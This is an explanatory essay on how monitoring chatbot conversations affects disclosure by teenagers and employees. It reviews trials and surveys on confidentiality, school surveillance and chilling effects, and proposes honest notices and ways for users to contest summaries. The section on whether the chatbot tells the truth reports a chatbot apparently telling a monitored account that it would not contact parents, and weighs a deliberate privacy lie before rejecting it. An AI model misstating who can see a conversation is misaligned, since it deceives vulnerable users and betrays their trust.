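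The location example is also a poor guide to monitoring a chatbot. A teenager who skips a dangerous party because a parent can see the map is safer, but one who stops telling a chatbot about skipped meals may keep skipping them. Deterrence helps when the monitored act is itself harmful, such as asking how to start a fire in a bedroom, but does harm when the act is asking for help.

### What a promise of confidentiality changes

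The best evidence on how teenagers react to a notice comes from a randomized trial about doctors. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues played recordings of a medical appointment to 562 students at three suburban California high schools. Each student heard one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would return.

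| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
| Completely confidential | 72% (137 of 190) |

Either promise also raised the share of students willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, from 39% to 46.5%. Ford and colleagues reported that the increase was unlikely to be due to chance (*P* = 0.02), although the result is less certain from the raw counts alone.

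A company that sends alerts can honestly promise confidentiality only with exceptions. In the trial, that promise raised students' willingness to return to the doctor by 9 percentage points compared with saying nothing about confidentiality, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 19. The trial therefore found no sign that mentioning the exceptions does worse than saying nothing. But students were 10 points more willing to return to a doctor who promised confidentiality without mentioning exceptions. A company that wants teenagers to keep using its chatbot has a commercial reason to make the same false promise of complete confidentiality.

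The students reported how they would act with a doctor on a tape, and real patients may act differently. Teenagers alone with a chatbot may also assume that nobody else will see what they say, whereas they may assume that a parent will hear everything they tell a doctor who doesn't mention confidentiality. In that case, the honest notice would tell chatbot users that they have less privacy than they thought, and it could reduce disclosure even though the doctor's promise increased it.

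Monitoring could seriously harm some teenagers. In *Confidentiality in health care*, an older survey of 1,295 high school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. A quarter said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Among those with a regular source of care, 86% would go to their usual doctor for a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse. This suggests that teenagers may take homework to a monitored chatbot and private questions to another one. A parent who sees steady use of the monitored chatbot would have no reason to suspect that the other was being used.

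### Students under monitoring software

School monitoring resembles chatbot monitoring, since software reads what students write and may alert an adult. *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (THE Journal, 2021) reports a survey in which 60% of students said they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew someone was monitoring them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, found a similar result the next year. About half of the students agreed that they do not share their "true thoughts or ideas" because they know that what they do online "may be monitored", and about 80% said they were more careful (Education Week, 2022).

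Students responding to the statement have to report both a behavior and its cause. A student who would never share private thoughts on a school laptop, monitored or not, has no good way to answer. The survey also has no comparison group of similar students without monitoring. "More careful" could mean that a student stopped insulting classmates or stopped searching for information about depression. The figures are good evidence that many students feel inhibited, but weaker evidence of how much they leave unsaid.

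Students' caution is understandable given how schools use monitoring software. In CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 70% of teachers said their school used it to find violations of disciplinary rules, while fewer than half said their school used it to detect mental health crises. According to Education Week, 13% of students at monitored schools said the software had outed them or an LGBTQ student they knew.

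Some students also got help because of monitoring. Among teachers whose schools used the software, 54% said it had connected students to a counselor, therapist or social worker, though 78% said it had identified students for discipline. These percentages count teachers who knew of any such use, so they don't show how many students got help or punishment, or whether the help worked. Staff also see only the students the software flagged, which leaves out those who kept quiet because of it.

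Students don't seem to be getting used to monitoring. CDT (2024) reported that discomfort with it had grown since the previous year. CDT's 2025 report, *Hand in Hand*, concluded that monitoring was still ubiquitous and that the harms persisted. The report drew on nationally representative surveys of 1,030 high school students, 1,018 parents and 806 teachers, according to CDT's announcement.

### A randomized test of self-censorship

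A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or searches because someone may be watching. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week test of this effect on 827 Swiss internet users. Every three days, each person received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. In a randomly chosen 70% of cases, both mentioned data surveillance. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in the United States, and its surveillance version covered women who deleted period-tracking apps because of the bans. Participants then said how comfortable they were searching for the subject, giving an opinion on it and disclosing something personal about it.

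Reading about surveillance made the same people slightly less comfortable with sharing opinions, searching and disclosing personal information. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale. The odds of being comfortable fell by 13% for searching and 23% for personal disclosure, so an 80% chance of being comfortable would drop to about 78% for searching and 75% for disclosure. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable overall, except with searching.

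These effects are much smaller than the school surveys would suggest, but the treatment was very mild: the articles raised participants' sense of being watched by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A message that a parent will receive a summary of tonight's conversation is far more personal, so we can't treat the small effects as an upper limit. The experiment mainly shows that the effect exists and that the survey results don't just reflect people who were already cautious.

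Festic and colleagues also review earlier research, including cases where people went silent or moved elsewhere. After leaks in June 2013 revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, traffic to sensitive Wikipedia articles fell significantly, and searches on DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy, rose. Other studies found little effect. A German law against online hate speech had no clear effect on the number or tone of Facebook comments, apart from a slight rise in deletions. Teaching Austrian students about data collection did not make them censor themselves.

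People may also keep talking to a chatbot but choose their words more carefully. In Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI*, a researcher describes a study in which some participants who knew their social media was being monitored posted less, expressed fewer emotions and used more "appropriate" language. If a teenager writes "I wasn't that hungry today" instead of "I'm starving myself", a detector is more likely to miss the danger, and a summary that accurately repeats the milder words would mislead a parent.

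### Employees

A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves workers' performance, which is often why employers use it. The analysis covered 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively.

An average near zero can hide cases where monitoring helps. *The Invisible Eye?* reports field studies of call centers. In one, employees handled calls better when less time passed between assessments. Frequent feedback may explain this, since an employee who hears on Tuesday about Monday's mistake can correct it. An employee can't benefit this way from a secret risk report on their AI conversations.

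#### Human and algorithmic watchers

Employees may react differently to being monitored by software than by a person. Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran four experiments on this, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In two of them, university students invented theme park attractions over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly evaluated them. The AI was a Zoom account the researchers had set up. Partway through, both the assistant and the feed told students that they were not producing enough ideas.

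| | AI watcher | Human watcher |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (157 students): average number of ideas | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| First experiment: criticized the monitoring | 31% | 7% |
| Second experiment (117 students): average number of ideas | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Second experiment: criticized the monitoring | 12% | 0% |

In the first experiment, the human assistant entered the room to speak, while the AI stayed throughout and sent text. The second experiment removed these differences, and students with the AI watcher still produced about 20% fewer ideas than those with the human watcher. They also felt less free, which helped explain their criticism but not their lower output. Neither experiment had a group without a watcher, so they can't show whether monitoring itself reduced the number of ideas.

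In another experiment, 107 people recalled being monitored by a person and by an AI. They reported a stronger desire to resist the AI, which included wanting to avoid the monitoring or "game" it. The difference was modest, at 3.5 for the AI and 2.9 for the person on a seven-point scale.

The purpose of the monitoring had a larger effect than whether an algorithm or a person did it. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call center where one or the other reviewed their calls, either to evaluate them or to help them improve. With an algorithm reviewing, people's wish to quit averaged 5.2 out of 7 when the purpose was evaluation and 4.3 when it was development. Replacing the algorithm with a person changed these averages by less than 0.3. When the purpose was development, people were no more bothered by the algorithm than by a human reviewer.

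This helps reconcile the results with those of Raveendhran and Fast (2021), who argued that people accept tracking more readily when they believe no human is looking. According to Schlund and Zitek, they found that people preferred feedback from an algorithm alone when the purpose was closer to development. People seem to dislike software when a misreading could count against them, and human reviewers when they don't want to be judged.

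A summary for an employer could combine both disadvantages, because the software that writes it may misread the conversation and the person who reads it may judge the employee. None of these experiments tested that combination, so it isn't clear how much worse employees would find it.

Fear of losing context also appears outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European workers who do small paid jobs online, in three waves, to study how they decide whether to comply with algorithmic surveillance, alter it or resist it. Surveillance was associated with less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, and all three influenced how workers responded. The effects were stronger when workers thought the software judged them out of context. This gives reason to expect resistance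 to summaries, which remove context by design. For example, an alert might show that an employee pasted in a client list but omit that they asked the AI to alphabetize it.

#### Hidden use of AI

Many employees already know how to hide their use of AI and are in the habit of doing so. In a 2025 survey across 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI at work said they had concealed it. The survey doesn't show that monitoring caused the concealment, because employees may have feared looking lazy or replaceable, or known that company rules prohibited the tool.

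Employees who want to avoid monitoring can ask about medical leave on a personal phone without harming the company. But if they move the client list to a personal account, they cause the leak that the monitoring was supposed to prevent. The company therefore has a security reason, as well as a moral one, to keep its monitoring narrow and to say clearly what it does not monitor.

### What to say before the first conversation

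Users should know about monitoring even if it makes some of them more guarded. Secret monitoring would keep users candid only until the first alert, after which teenagers would tell their friends and employees would tell their colleagues. It also prevents users from deciding what to disclose.

The evidence supports a notice that describes both what the overseer sees and what stays private. For the 15-year-old, it might read:

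> Your parent gets an alert if you write about seriously hurting yourself, or if signs of an eating problem keep coming up. A trained person at our company reads the conversation first. Your parent doesn't get your chats or a list of what you talk about. We'll tell you before we send an alert unless waiting would be dangerous.

The employee's notice needs to admit more, because the company can usually obtain the conversation:

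> If you paste client data here, the security team gets an alert that doesn't include your name at first. Your manager can't open your chats. The company stores them, and an investigator can read them for a recorded reason. For anything personal, use your own account on your own device.

A company must not send either notice unless it is true. If the manager can get a transcript by asking a friend in the security team, the promise will fail the first time that happens.

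The full notice of monitoring should appear before the first message and again whenever the settings change, because a warning right after a teenager mentions skipping lunch could end the conversation at its most useful point. A small permanent sign can link to the notice, and the company can save its specific warning for when a reviewer decides to send an alert.

#### The UK Children's Code

The UK's Children's Code already requires online services that let parents monitor a child's activity or location to give the child "an obvious sign" when monitoring is on. These services should also explain their parental controls in a way that suits the child's age. The data protection regulator has applied the code since 2021 to online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The regulator must consider the code when judging whether a company has broken data protection law, although the code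 is not a statute.

The rule fits location tracking well, because an icon can light up when a parent turns tracking on. Alerts are harder to represent because software reads every message, even if the parent receives nothing all year. An accurate icon would always be lit, and the child would soon stop noticing it. It also wouldn't show whether the parent gets rare alerts or reads everything. Tapping the icon should therefore show who can see what, when each setting was turned on, and every alert already sent.

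The code doesn't cover adult employees, but an employer can use the same design. An icon on the company's assistant would remind employees that they are using a company account before they start to type about a grievance.

### Whether the chatbot tells the truth

A teenager is more likely to ask the chatbot "Can my mom see this?" than to look for a help page. The chatbot can't answer correctly unless the company gives it the account's current settings. Without them, it may guess, as ChatGPT apparently did when it told a test account with alerts turned on that it wouldn't contact the parents.

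Falsely telling a suicidal teenager that a chat is private might lead them to say more, which would give the company a chance to save a life. The trial by Ford and colleagues lends this some support, since complete confidentiality attracted more students than confidentiality with exceptions. But the lie works only if teenagers don't find out, and every alert reveals it to the teenager. A teenager who discovers it during a crisis may then distrust the counselor or doctor the parent finds. The lie also wrongs the teenager, who disclosed something in return for a promise the company never intended to keep.

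A correct answer can be short: "I won't send your parent this chat. If you seem to be in serious danger, someone at the company may read it and alert them." If the chatbot doesn't know the settings, it should say so and link to the page that shows them. On a company account, it should never call a conversation private just because it can't see who has access.

Companies could test this before launch by writing 50 versions of the question, including indirect ones such as "promise you won't tell", and trying each on accounts with different settings. Any answer that promises more privacy than the account has should count as a failure, even if the rest of the reply is kind and helpful.

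### Letting the user see the summary first

An alert about immediate danger can't wait for the user to preview it, but most other summaries can. The research on families suggests going further than a preview. If parents learn mostly from what their children choose to tell them, a company could give the weekly summary only to the teenager, who could share all, part or none of it. Of the parents' posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, 37% described supervising a child's use from outside, but only 3% described joining in. A summary that the teenager brings to a parent could give them a way to look at the chatbot together.

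This would also change the summary's purpose from evaluating people to helping them understand themselves, which people in the call center experiment found much easier to accept. A teenager might notice that most late-night chats are about the same friend, and an employee might learn which tasks the assistant handles badly. But the company must not simply relabel surveillance as "development", because people who later found the summary in a disciplinary file would have good reason to distrust every later notice.

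With this design, a teenager who is hiding something won't share it, so the company still needs separate alerts for serious danger. A parent may also demand to see the summary each week. The company can make that harder by creating a summary only when the teenager asks for one and leaving no sign of whether they did, though no privacy setting can prevent a determined parent from standing beside the child.

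### How the user can contest a summary

Contesting a summary matters most after it has gone out, when a parent may already have taken away the phone or a manager may have opened an investigation. The user should receive the exact text the overseer received. Otherwise, an employee may spend a meeting defending the client list without knowing that the summary also mentioned resentment.

Someone other than the person who approved the summary should decide the complaint. If the complaint comes from an employee, that person should also be outside the employee's line of management, and the employer should not make a disciplinary decision until the employee has answered. Van Zoonen and colleagues' finding about lost context suggests that the form should ask, "What did the summary leave out?" This is more useful than a box marked "inaccurate", because a summary may leave out context even if every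 sentence in it is true.

If the complaint succeeds, the correction should reach everyone who received the original, as prominently as the original did. A parent who got a text message at midnight about self-harm shouldn't have to search a settings menu to learn that it was withdrawn. The company should also keep complaints out of its risk scores, or employees will learn that objecting makes them look suspicious.

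Companies could publish how many alerts users contest and how many of those the companies withdraw. The figures would understate the false alarms, since many teenagers would rather forget an alert than argue about it. But a high rate of successful complaints would show that the alerts need work, and evidence that the process is fair might persuade wary users to stay.

### Testing a notice with real users

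A company with millions of users could directly measure what existing research leaves uncertain by randomly giving new teenage users one of several accurate notices. One might begin with what stays private and another with what triggers an alert. The company could compare how many teenagers in each group kept using the chatbot and how many mentioned distress.

Such a trial needs many people because disclosures are rare. If 5% of teenagers would normally mention serious distress in a month, the company would need about 6,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%. That is more than eight times as many people as the whole Swiss experiment had, but a small number for a popular chatbot.

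If fewer teenagers mention distress, the chat records alone would not show why. The teenagers may have gone silent, moved to another chatbot or talked to a parent instead, and only the last would be good news. An independent researcher could use an anonymous survey to ask a sample of each group where they last took a serious worry. The company should agree in advance to publish the results and to stop using any notice that clearly drives teenagers away from help.
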